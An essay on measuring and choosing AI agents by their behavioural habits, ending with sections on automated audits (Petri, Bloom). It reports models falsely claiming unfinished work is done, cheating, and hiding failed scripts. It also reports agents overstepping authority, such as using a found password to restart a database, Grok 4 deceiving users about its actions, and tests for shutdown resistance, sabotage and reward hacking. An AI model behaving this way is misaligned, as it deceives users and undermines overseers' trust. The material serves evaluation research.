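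Seymour Epstein's reply, in 1979, was to average. As *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* recounts, he showed for several kinds of response that reliability climbs as a researcher combines more occasions. The general form of the Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the gain. If behaviour in one situation correlates with behaviour in another at $r$, the average over $k$ situations correlates with the average over $k$ others at

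$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

With Mischel's 0.30 and ten situations, this gives 3/3.7, or about 0.81. Both men can therefore be right, because an average over ten situations predicts another such average much better than one act predicts another. An engineer who will hand a model 500 tickets can confidently use its profile to predict how it will behave on average, but the profile is little help in predicting what it will do on the next ticket.

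A person's averages could also be stable only because the person keeps meeting the same situations from week to week. An evaluator of models can rule this out by computing the two averages from two sets of tasks with none in common. AgentHabit did this, and a model's averages on nine tasks were usually enough to identify it from its averages on the others. This is good evidence against the strongest form of the objection, at least for those 18 models and that kind of task.

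Banerjee and Raichura's results are more mixed. They took 9,191 runs by six coding agents and described each run by 12 features, such as its length, its errors, and the share of steps spent searching, editing or testing. They trained a classifier to predict success from these features and calculated how much each feature contributed to each run's prediction. Their measure is the average similarity of these contributions between pairs of runs, where 1 means identical patterns and 0 means unrelated ones.

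| Agent | Across all tasks | Within one task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.81 | 43% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.77 | 0.56 | 38% |
| Llama 405B | 0.07 | 0.35 | 26% |
| Llama 70B | 0.07 | 0.31 | 17% |
| Llama 8B | 0.09 | 0.32 | 15% |

The sixth agent, GPT-4o, had too few repeated tasks for a fair comparison. The Llama agents' approach depended heavily on the task, much as situationists think people's behavior depends on the situation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to have a more consistent way of working across tasks.

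The size of the gap is doubtful, however. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the 12 features directly, all six agents fell between 0.28 and 0.54, and the Claude models no longer stood apart. The Llama agents also shared a harness, which may explain some of the difference. And the measure compares an agent's runs only with each other, so it can't show whether they differ from another agent's.

Behaviour that varies with the situation doesn't rule out a personality. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) cites a study of Reddit users in which 72% to 74% of the variation in trait-related behaviour lay within individuals, though some of that was measurement noise. In one current psychological theory, a trait is a distribution of momentary states around a stable level. A behavioural profile describes a habit in a similar way. Mischel himself later argued, with Yuichi Shoda, that the way a person's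 behaviour changes between situations can be a stable characteristic. The agent that reports doubtful dates only when they affect a payment would score badly for consistency, even though the engineer can rely on its policy.

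## Deciding whether a model suits a job

An accurate profile shows the engineer what an agent tends to do, but she still has to decide whether that suits her. This is easy with a capability score, where higher is nearly always better, but harder with a habit such as asking questions. An agent that never asks will sometimes build the wrong thing, and one that asks about everything will take too much of her time. The right amount is somewhere in between and depends on the job.

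Work psychologists study the same problem in people as person-environment fit. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) cites Amy Kristof's 1996 review for the theory, which predicts that a trait helps when it matches the demands of the situation and hurts when it conflicts with them. Agreeableness, for example, helps collaborative teams but hurts people in competitive negotiations, so whether an agreeable applicant is a good one depends on the job.

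### Interviewing a model

In *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick recommends choosing models much as a company hires people. In one test, he asked several models to rate a short pitch for GuacaDrone, a company that would deliver guacamole by drone, from 1 to 10, ten times each. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but the models differed widely from one another. Grok and Microsoft Copilot liked the idea, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 were more sceptical. Mollick would have given it 2 at most. He points out that a consistent gap of 3 or 4 points would push a company's decisions in the same direction every time it asked for advice, and that some companies may want an adviser who embraces risk and others may not want one.

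Asking a model to rate the same pitch ten times is closer to a work sample than to an interview. The model does a small piece of the job instead of describing itself, which avoids the main problem with self-reports. The repetitions also show how much its answer varies by chance. But a company can't tell from one pitch what a high rating means. It could learn more from twenty pitches, including some that experts consider good. If the model rates every pitch three points too high but ranks them sensibly, the company can subtract the three points. If it gives every pitch an 8, its ratings can't help the company choose between them, whether the company is bold or cautious.

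Mollick also asked four models for a paragraph about someone holding their newborn with 47 words left to speak in their lifetime. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost count of the words, a failure of ability. GPT-5 tended towards complex metaphor, which is a matter of fit because some readers would enjoy it.

For organisations that need something more rigorous, Mollick points to GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote realistic tasks that take a person four to seven hours. Models and other experts did the tasks, and a third group graded the results without knowing which came from a machine. GDPval measures the quality of finished work, and Mollick notes that even such tests don't reveal a model's attitude when it makes decisions. A company that copies the procedure could include some tasks that leave the model a choice, and ask its graders both which result is better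 work and which they would want for the job.

### A success curve with two sides

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turn the idea of a right amount into a formula. They start from item response theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Its usual curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

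where $\theta$ is the ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the question and $a$ sets how steeply the curve rises. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. More ability always raises it.

A curve that only rises or only falls is unsuitable for propensities, because a model can fail by having too much or too little of one. Suppose a model must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500, so the model most likely to choose correctly is one with moderate risk aversion.

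Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a'(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the propensity, and the task's "ideal band" runs from a lower limit $b_l$ to an upper limit $b_u$. The first factor is small when the model has too little of the propensity, and the second is small when it has too much.

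The other two terms correct for the width of the band. If $r$ is half the width, then

$$a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1, \qquad A = \frac{1}{\sigma(a'r)^2}$$

This correction makes success certain in the middle of the band and close to 50% likely at the edges. Without it, a narrow band would have a low peak, implying that even a perfectly balanced model often fails tasks that need a fine balance. For the choice of gambles, the paper gives an example band from −3 to 1 on a scale where higher numbers mean more caution. With $a = 1$, a model at −1 always succeeds. The chance of success is about 90% at 0, 54% at 1 and 4% at 3.

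If more of a quality never hurts, the upper limit is infinite and the second factor becomes 1, leaving the ordinary curve. In this framework, a capability is the special case of a quality with no upper limit.

### Finding the band and the model's place on it

GPT-4.1 sets the band for each question using a rubric that describes levels of the propensity from −3 to +3. It first picks the option an unbiased agent would choose. It then works down from 0, judging whether an agent at each level would still choose that option more than half the time. The last level that passes is the lower limit, and GPT-4.1 finds the upper limit the same way, working up from 0. In one question, a researcher can take a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400, or a 75.2% chance of $515. The band runs from −1 to +3 because the guaranteed $500 is also the best option on average, so caution does no harm, but a strong preference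 for risk would lead a model to gamble.

The evaluator then gives a model many such questions and finds the value of $\theta$ that makes its pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote 1,412 multiple-choice questions covering four propensities: preferring red to blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one doesn't know about. They kept the questions easy so that ability wouldn't limit the results. They tested GPT-4o, o1 and ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

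Without any special prompt, the small Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion, which makes it strongly risk-seeking, and the other models scored between −1.34 and 1.10. Some of these scores mean little. GPT-4o's −1.34, for example, had a fit statistic of about zero, so the bands explained almost none of the variation in which risk questions it answered correctly.

The team then tested whether propensities help predict success on other tasks. They trained a classifier to predict whether a model would answer each question correctly. One version used only the question's demands on 18 capabilities, and another also used its demands on the propensities. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

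On 360 questions, half of them impossible to answer from the text provided, adding the demand for ultracrepidarianism raised the average AUROC by 0.016 to 0.019, depending on the prompt. On six existing tests, including the SAT and the LSAT, adding propensities raised it by 0.0015 when the classifier was trained on other questions from the same tests, a gain that could easily be chance. When the classifier was trained without any questions from the test it was predicting, the average gain was 0.019, and AUROC rose for 10 of the 12 models (p = 0.0068).

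A gain of 0.019 is real but small, putting about 19 more pairs in every thousand in the right order. It is also indirect evidence for measuring models' propensities, because the added information described the questions and not the models. Propensities probably matter little on exam questions with one correct answer. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long, agentic and social tasks, but they haven't tested that.

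I find the idea of a band more useful for choosing a model than this way of setting it. GPT-4.1 can work out a band for the gambles because one answer is correct. A rubric can't be used to work out whether the engineer wants three changed lines or a new module, so she has to set the limits herself. She should also distinguish a narrow band from no band, as the paper does. A release that allows only small changes has a narrow band for change size. If nobody on the team cares about emoji in closing messages, every level is acceptable, and she can leave that axis out of the comparison.

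### When a question is worth asking

Minutes of the user's time are often the simplest way to set the limits. Let a question cost the user $q$ minutes and a wrong guess cost $w$, and let $p$ be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong. Guessing costs $pw$ on average. If the answer settles the matter, asking costs $q$, so the agent should ask when

$$p > \frac{q}{w}$$

If a question takes 2 minutes and a wrong guess takes 60 to fix, asking saves time on average once the chance of a wrong guess exceeds 1 in 30. An agent that is 95% sure should still ask, because its chance of being wrong is 1 in 20.

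The threshold moves a great deal with the costs:

| Situation | Cost of a question | Cost of a wrong guess | Ask when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer is at her desk | 2 minutes | 60 minutes | 1 in 30 |
| The question interrupts a meeting | 20 minutes | 60 minutes | 1 in 3 |
| A test would catch the mistake at once | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 2 in 5 |
| Restoring lost customer data takes two working days | 2 minutes | 960 minutes | 1 in 480 |

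If the answer settles the matter only half the time, each threshold doubles, because half of the questions don't settle anything. The calculation includes only the losses the engineer thinks of. If a wrong date sends a customer's payment out a month late, $w$ should include the customer's loss too.

How often an agent asks is less important than when it asks. Suppose that 20 tickets in 100 contain a real ambiguity, that a guess is wrong in 30% of those, and that the other 80 tickets are clear. With the engineer at her desk, the totals are:

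| Policy | Questions | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 360 minutes |
| Always ask | 100 | 200 minutes |
| Ask on a random fifth of tickets | 20 | 328 minutes |
| Ask only on ambiguous tickets | 20 | 40 minutes |

The last two agents ask at identical rates, but one loses eight times as much time as the other. The ranking also depends on how long it takes to ask a question and to fix a wrong guess. If a wrong guess took only 10 minutes to fix, an agent that never asks would lose 60 minutes, and one that always asks would still lose 200.

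### The two agents and the two teams

On the date-parser ticket, neither agent stopped to ask. The patching agent guessed and left a note saying so, which is often the best policy. Suppose the note takes the engineer half a minute to read and lets her catch a wrong guess early, so that she loses 10 minutes to it instead of 60. If $p$ is the probability that the guess is wrong, this policy takes an average of $0.5 + 10p$ minutes of her time. A note takes less of her time than a silent guess when $p$ is above 1%, and a question takes less than a note only when $p$ is above 15%.

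To compare the agents across a whole job, the engineer can add up the expected cost on every axis that matters:

$$\text{cost} = \sum_{\text{axes}} \sum_k p_k c_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of runs with label $k$, which comes from the profile, and $c_k$ is the time she loses to a run with that label, which depends on the job. If the agent has a 30% chance of picking the wrong reading of the doubtful date, she loses an average of 18 minutes to a silent guess and 3.5 minutes to a guess with a note. The patching agent reports the date in 75% of runs and the rewriting agent in 10%.

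This example about the size of the change uses invented numbers. The team needs 2 minutes to review a minimal change, 10 for a tidy-up and 45 for a new module. The patching agent makes these changes in 81%, 15% and 4% of runs, and the rewriting agent in 10%, 20% and 70%. A rewrite saves two hours of the team's own work if it has wanted a new parser for two years, but a team that has to release tonight gains nothing from one.

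| Minutes per ticket | Patching agent | Rewriting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful date | 7.1 | 16.6 |
| Review | 4.9 | 33.7 |
| **Total for tonight's release** | **12.0** | **50.3** |
| Value of a new parser | −4.8 | −84.0 |
| **Total for the team that wants a new parser** | **7.2** | **−33.7** |

The first team should choose the patching agent and the second the rewriting agent. If one line in the prompt could raise the rewriting agent's rate of reporting to 90%, it would save either team another 11.6 minutes. The agent still wouldn't suit tonight's release, because most of the time it would take up there is spent on review.

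Adding up the losses on each axis leaves out any interaction between them. For example, a silent guess could be harder to find in a new module than in a three-line patch. The sum also treats a certain loss of one hour as equal to a 1 in 10 chance of losing ten hours, which a team with a deadline may not accept. Even so, making rough estimates forces the engineer to state what she needs before she looks at the profiles.

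### Changing a habit with an instruction

If no agent fits, the engineer can try to change one. In AgentHabit, Song and colleagues tested how well this works on two open Google models, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 12B. For each of the 23 axes, they found the behaviour a model showed least often and added an instruction to its system prompt asking for it. The model then did all 86 tasks once with each instruction.

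On average, the requested behaviours rose from 3.6% to 23.0% of runs for the larger model and from 3.3% to 21.5% for the smaller one. Individual results differed greatly, as these for the larger model show.

| Requested behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss a loosely related topic instead of the task | 1.9% | 100.0% |
| Use emoji or ornamental symbols throughout | 16.5% | 98.4% |
| Ask the user both before and after the first answer | 6.3% | 52.7% |
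| Claim to have checked the result without showing the check | 2.2% | 46.5% |
| Leave out whatever depends on a missing fact | 1.6% | 11.6% |
| Give a source for every important claim | 4.1% | 6.6% |
| Run code mainly to test the answer | 0.4% | 1.2% |

The median change was only 5.8 percentage points, so a few very responsive habits account for most of the average.

The experiment put prompting at a disadvantage in two ways. It asked for each model's rarest behaviour, and no user would want some of those behaviours, such as claiming to have checked something without showing the check. The rates also include runs in which the behaviour couldn't occur. If few tasks contain conflicting requirements, a model that always follows an instruction about conflicts will still have a low rate. These problems don't fully explain the results in the last two rows, because users often want models to source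 claims and test answers, and most tasks probably offered an opportunity for at least one of them.

Some instructions also changed habits that they didn't mention. On the same 0-to-1 measure as above, adding an instruction moved the profile by an average of 0.29 on the targeted axis and 0.10 on the other 22. Part of the 0.10 is noise, because runs differ even without a new instruction. But the instruction to wander off topic moved the other axes by 0.55. An engineer who adds a line to the prompt should therefore measure the whole profile again, or at least the axes that matter to her.

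The two models responded similarly to the 22 instructions they shared, with a correlation of 0.91. A few very large changes inflate that figure, and the rank correlation was 0.69. Results from one model are a reasonable first guess about a closely related model, but the study doesn't show that they carry over to other model families or to much larger models.

### Training on another model's runs

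Song and colleagues also tried to make Gemma 4 12B behave more like Claude Opus 5, the model whose profile was furthest from Gemma's. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trained Gemma to reproduce 258 recorded Opus runs, and direct preference optimisation, which used 774 pairs of runs to train Gemma to favour Opus's way of doing a task over its own.

On 17 new tasks, the similarity between Gemma's profile and Opus's went from 0.604 to 0.601 after training with the first method and to 0.607 after the second. Neither change was distinguishable from chance. The 95% intervals rule out an increase of more than about 0.04, which is roughly a tenth of the distance between the two profiles. The trained models' profiles kept a similarity above 0.90 to the original Gemma's.

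Developers routinely shape their models' conduct in training with far more data than was used here, so I wouldn't conclude from this result that training can't change habits. The fine-tuning made 27 updates with one method and 75 with the other, to a small set of weights added to one 12-billion-parameter model. It also didn't single out the 23 behaviours, so the model could have learned Opus's phrasing or its facts about the tasks instead. Still, a few hundred recorded runs probably won't give a cheap model the habits of an expensive one.

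### Prompts that describe a character

A prompt can describe a personality instead of asking for a behaviour. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) did this in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, using strings of adjectives such as "extremely messy, extremely irresponsible, extremely lazy", then ran standard tests of knowledge and safety. Prompts for low conscientiousness lowered safety scores by 20 to 40 percentage points and substantially lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Prompts for high extraversion lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, by 4.6 to 9.4 points.

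These results show that a character description can worsen a model's performance on tasks the description doesn't mention. They are weaker evidence that a trait of conscientiousness causes the effect, because a model told to be extremely careless may simply be following instructions when it answers carelessly. A trait also doesn't easily explain why a prompt that combined low conscientiousness with low agreeableness and high neuroticism lowered MMLU scores by less than 3 points, when low conscientiousness alone had lowered them a lot. Fitz and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one prompt format and that small changes in wording can have large effects.

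Keluskar and colleagues told every agent in a team to be "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish" and so on, then counted the milestones the team reached. The same trait mattered in some jobs and much less in others, which fits Kristof's theory fairly well.

| Model | Coding, normal | Coding, disagreeable | Research, normal | Research, disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 10.5 | 10.8 |
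| GPT-4o | 10.9 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| Grok-3 | 14.4 | 10.9 | 17.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.7 | 8.8 | 9.7 | 5.8 |

The research task was to develop ideas through discussion, and three of the four models did much worse at it. In coding, only Grok-3's drop was statistically significant. Keluskar and colleagues suggest that code has to follow strict rules however rudely its authors speak to one another, while a research idea depends on the discussion. That is plausible, but the coding comparison used only five tasks, and the drops for GPT-4o and DeepSeek are large enough that a bigger study might well confirm them.

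In a third task, a buyer and a seller bargained over a product. Disagreeable GPT-4o agents reached agreement in 1% of negotiations, compared with 37% normally and 71% for agreeable ones. These figures measure how often the two sides agreed, not what price they got, so they don't necessarily contradict the theory's prediction that agreeableness harms negotiators. A company that wants an agent to hold out for a good price would need to know the prices before it could judge the fit.

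The adjectives caused much of the damage. When the team replaced them with "direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus", GPT-4o's research score recovered to 8.9 and its rate of agreement to 16%. Grok-3's and DeepSeek's research scores stayed almost as low as before. An engineer who wants an agent to challenge her assumptions should probably describe the behavior she wants, with an instruction such as "if an input has two readings, say which one you chose", rather than the agent's character.

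### Whether a good prompt makes the profile irrelevant

Some evidence suggests that a company may not need to pay to measure models' defaults, because it could choose the most capable model and change its behavior with a good prompt. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave each model seven prompts that asked for different levels of a propensity. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the requested and measured levels correlated at 0.9 or more. In the experiment with shortened coding issues, strong encouragement also got Claude Sonnet 4 to ask more often when something was missing.

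But a correlation only shows that a model moves in the requested direction. When the team asked GPT-4o for the extremes of −3 and +3 on ultracrepidarianism, it scored −1.77 and 1.34, even though the correlation was 0.97. The encouragement that worked on Claude Sonnet 4 had no effect on Qwen 3 Coder and made Llama 3.1 question almost everything. Fitz and colleagues also cite research in which models followed their system prompt less closely as a conversation went on, which could matter in long runs.

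An engineer needs to know an agent's defaults even if she can override them with instructions. She won't add a line about ambiguous dates to the prompt until she knows that the agent guesses at them silently. She also can't write a line for every choice that a ticket leaves open, and the agent will follow its defaults on the ones she hasn't thought of. And many people use an agent through a product whose system prompt they can't edit.

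I think the objection is right about some habits and wrong about others, and a small test can show which. The engineer could write one plain instruction for each of the three or four habits she cares about, give the same instructions to both agents, and run them on tickets she didn't use while writing the instructions. If the rewriting agent's rate of reporting rises from 10% to 90%, she can ignore the difference in reporting between the agents and choose by the size of their changes. If it rises only to 30%, the default still matters. The default profile is then most useful for drawing up a shortlist, and she can base her final choice on the profile measured with her own prompt.

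### Whether matching helps in practice

Evidence that matching a model's habits to a user improves results in real work is limited. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) provides the most direct evidence, from pairing people with AI agents that had different prompted personalities. It reports that the pairing affected outcomes "from the lab to the field", and that a one-line personality description could change both the quality of the work and how well it did in the market. It also notes that earlier studies looked at people's preferences with older systems, or at personalised content that a system produced once, rather than at people working with an AI agent.

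This is encouraging, but it doesn't quite test the kind of fit a buyer needs. The personalities came from a prompt, so the result is about adjusting an agent, not choosing between models by their defaults. Matching an agent to someone's personality is also different from matching it to a job, because an engineer who wants a small patch before a release may want a rewrite a month later.

The engineer can run a small trial. For a month, she assigns each ticket to one of the two agents at random, so that her colleagues can't give the hard ones to the agent they trust. For each ticket, her team records the minutes it spends answering the agent's questions, reviewing its changes and repairing its wrong guesses. If the true difference between the agents is 38 minutes per ticket, as in the example for tonight's release, and the standard deviation across tickets is 40 minutes, about 18 tickets per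 agent would give her an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 10-minute difference with the same probability would take about 250 tickets per agent.

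## Looking for harmful habits with automated audits

A habit such as rewriting a whole module can suit one team and annoy another, but other habits are faults in any job. If the rewriting agent skips two of the six date formats in a ticket and reports that all six work, the false report helps no team. A fault is behaviour that leaves every user worse off, in expectation, than the alternatives open to the agent.

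Claiming that unfinished work is done and hiding a known problem are clearly faults, but acting beyond the request is harder to judge. Some teams like an agent that fixes a spelling mistake in a neighbouring function. But an agent that finds a password in a configuration file and uses it to restart the production database has exceeded its authority, even if the restart helps. Most of the overreach in the DevOps benchmark was more like the restart than the spelling fix.

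Engineers can compare styles of work by measuring how often each occurs in ordinary use, but a serious fault may be too rare to find that way. A fault that occurs in 1 run in 500 has an 82% chance of never appearing in 100 runs. Evaluators therefore build situations designed to elicit the fault, and they now use other models for much of this work.

### Work that looks finished

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that such faults are common. He drew mostly on his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which he often ran for long periods without supervision on very hard projects. The models stopped early and claimed to have finished, played down problems, and cheated without saying so. On some kinds of task, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

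In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for something. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't. In another case, an agent ran a script to set up new machines, saw it fail, and reported that the job was done.

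Greenblatt attributes these faults to training, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour a grader scores highly. If the grader can't distinguish a finished job from one that only looks finished, both earn the same reward, and the second usually takes less work. He calls the result "apparent-success-seeking" and thinks it comes from a mix of learned habits rather than a plan to deceive or sabotage anyone. This would explain why he sees the faults mostly on long tasks that are hard to check, and why he expects fewer of them in ordinary coding under close supervision.

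The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is one expert's experience, not a controlled count. Greenblatt chose his tasks and prompts as he went along. He also moved to tasks that invite cheating at about the time Opus 4.6 came out, so he is rightly cautious about his impression that it cheats more than Opus 4.5. He gave about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable work, but thought they would very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what a good answer is.

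### Dishonesty or inability

The most important reply is that some of these failures reflect a lack of capability. An agent can't report a flaw it hasn't noticed, and Greenblatt accepts that he often can't tell whether it had noticed. In one case, agents built a set of questions that each needed several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away the answer to a middle step. The model presented a tidy sample without comment when asked to show some examples, but named the flaw at once when asked whether there were any issues.

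Like any capability probe, that second question can lead the model to think there is something to find. Greenblatt once asked a model to look for issues when there were none, and it repeatedly asked him where the problem was. The failed set-up script is better evidence of bad conduct because the error messages were in the agent's own record. The agent also readily confirmed the failure when asked, although it could have worked that out at that point by rereading the output.

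Another reply, from the developers' side, was that current models' faults are much milder than many safety researchers had feared. The models don't seem to pursue hidden goals or plan to subvert their training, and they generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agrees with most of this. The point matters a great deal for predicting catastrophe but very little to the engineer, who loses the same hour to a false report whatever caused it. The cause does affect the remedy, because inability should shrink as models improve, but a habit that training rewards may not.

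Some readers also objected to Greenblatt's remark that he would consider a human colleague pathologically dishonest for behaving this way. A manager who saw a hundred new employees make the same first mistake wouldn't say that about them, and each run of a model is more like a new employee than an old one. People in large organisations also oversell their work, because looking competent often helps them get promoted. Both points weaken the comparison, but the model's reports were still false.

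### Counting false reports

An evaluator could test Greenblatt's claim with tasks that have a hidden check, which the evaluator can run and the agent can't see. The useful figure is

$$H = P(\text{claims success} \mid \text{work unfinished})$$

and not the share of all runs that end in a false claim, because that share also depends on how often the agent fails.

Suppose an older agent leaves 50 of 100 tasks unfinished and claims success on 20% of those, while a newer one leaves only 5 unfinished and claims success on 80%. The older agent makes 10 false claims and the newer one 4, so the newer one looks more honest. But if users then give the newer agent harder tasks, half of which it can't finish, it will make 40 false claims per 100 tasks at the same rate. Greenblatt distrusts comparisons on a fixed set of tasks for this reason. In his experience, the faults cluster near the limit of what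 a model can do, and that limit moves with each release.

### How Petri runs an audit

Hidden checks take time to build, and each one covers a single kind of fault. *Petri* is a much quicker way to look for many kinds. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has since handed it to Meridian Labs, the nonprofit behind Inspect Scout. In the current version, which Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents, an audit runs as follows:

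1. The evaluator writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a situation and of what to look for. For the date parser, it might say that a user asks a coding agent to support six date formats, that one of them proves very hard to support, and that the auditor should see whether the closing report admits this.
2. An auditor model fills in the details. It writes the system prompt, invents the user and defines tools such as a terminal.
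3. The target, which is the model under test, starts work. The auditor plays the user and also makes up what the tools return. If the target runs the parser's tests, no tests actually run, and the auditor writes the output that a terminal might show.
4. If the target refuses or the conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can roll it back to an earlier point and try another message. A conversation has at most 30 turns by default.
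5. A judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as unprompted sycophancy, and cites the messages that support each score.

The package comes with more than 170 seeds. An optional filter checks the auditor's messages for realism before the target sees them.

Rolling back helps to find faults but makes it harder to say how often they occur. If an agent makes a false claim in 10% of attempts, an auditor with five independent attempts will see at least one in

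$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

or 41% of audits. An audit of this kind resembles a test of maximum performance in reverse, because it shows how badly a model can behave when another model is trying to bring that out. An evaluator who wants something closer to a rate can switch the feature off.

The auditor can also suggest the behavior it is testing for. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing on its own initiative. In some of them, the auditor asked "Are there any authorities that should know?", so the test measured whether the model followed instructions instead. Anthropic rewrote the auditor's prompt to reduce the problem, but Petri users should still check a sample of the transcripts for leading questions.

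The same tests showed that a story can easily mislead a model. Some models tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. They seem to have responded partly to plot details, such as a secret memo and a worried employee, and not only to harm. An auditor that writes dramatic scenes may therefore provoke behaviour that ordinary work wouldn't.

### What Petri found

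The first release tested 14 models with 111 seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) followed in January with 181 seeds and newer models. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran every seed once, producing 362 transcripts per target. Three judges, each from a different developer, then scored every transcript, giving 1,086 sets of scores per target.

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall, and both rarely deceived users or helped with misuse. OpenAI's models were the least likely to take drastic actions nobody had requested. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. Often, it acted on its own initiative and then misrepresented what it had done when the user asked. For a buyer, that combination is worse than either fault alone, because users can't rely on asking the model to find out whether it overstepped.

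These scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because an average depends on how many seeds could provoke the behaviour. The choice of judge may also affect the scores. In the first release, five models served as both auditors and judges, and Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family.

Version 2.0 also used a realism filter and rewritten seeds to make the audits harder to recognise as tests. Together these reduced the rate at which Claude models mentioned being tested by a median of 47.3%. Several models also took less unprompted initiative, but this doesn't necessarily mean they behaved better. When the team read the transcripts, it found that the temptations now came later and were surrounded by ordinary details, so some models had probably missed them. The product formula for reporting also applies to misconduct, because a model has to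 notice an opportunity before it can misuse it.

Audits have become more realistic since then. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Audits then passed for real work in 32.8% of side-by-side comparisons, up from 4.6% but still below the 50% that guessing would give. The rate of reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task, didn't change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about older audits, though only for reward hacking. Anthropic has since announced Petri 3.0 with an add-on called Dish, which can run the target with the harness and system prompt it would have in real use.

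### From a description to a rate

Petri explores many behaviours, while its companion Bloom measures one. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, start from a written description of a behaviour, for instance "the agent says the work is complete when it has skipped part of it". One model works out how the behaviour might show itself and why it matters. It or another model then writes a set of detailed scenarios, each with a user, a system prompt and an environment. An auditor plays these out with the target, and a judge scores each run from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour. The headline figure is the elicitation rate:

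$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[s_i \geq 7]$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of run $i$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If 12 of 100 runs score 7 or more, $E$ is 0.12. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, generates the scenarios and a scoring rubric from the description, then passes both to Petri's auditor and judge.

Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models on four behaviours: encouraging a user's delusions, sabotaging a long task, resisting shutdown, and favouring themselves when acting as neutral judges. They did three sets of 100 runs for each combination of model and behaviour. Unlike the other three tests, the sabotage test uses a system prompt that instructs the model to carry out a secret harmful task. It therefore measures whether a model can and will sabotage on request, and provides little evidence about whether it would do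 so unasked.

Bloom ranked four Claude models on self-favouring in the same order as Anthropic's earlier tests had. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured itself less when it was allowed to reason more, mainly because it more often recognised the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own entry.

### How far to trust the scores

Nobody knows the true rate of most of these behaviours, so Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on habits they had added themselves. They wrote system prompts that each gave a Claude model one of ten odd habits, such as flattery or growing more cheerful as a conversation went on, and hid those prompts from the judge. Bloom scored the altered model clearly higher than the ordinary one for nine of the ten habits. The exception was self-promotion, because in the transcripts the ordinary model already promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

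They also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of several judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. This is good agreement for such subjective labels, but with only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval for Opus 4.1 runs from about 0.75 to 0.92. The team had also refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably favoured them.

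The choice of auditor can matter as much as the choice of judge. In tests for the habit of growing more cheerful, the altered model's score differed from the ordinary model's by about 6 points out of 10 when Opus 4.1 was the auditor, but by only 1 when GPT-5 was. A low elicitation rate may therefore mean that the auditor is bad at provoking the behaviour.

Rankings are sturdier than the rates themselves, though not always by much. Gupta and colleagues ranked the four Claude models for self-favouring under different settings and measured the consistency of the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are the same. From W and the number of settings $m$, one can work out the average rank correlation between any two settings:

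$$\bar{r} = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

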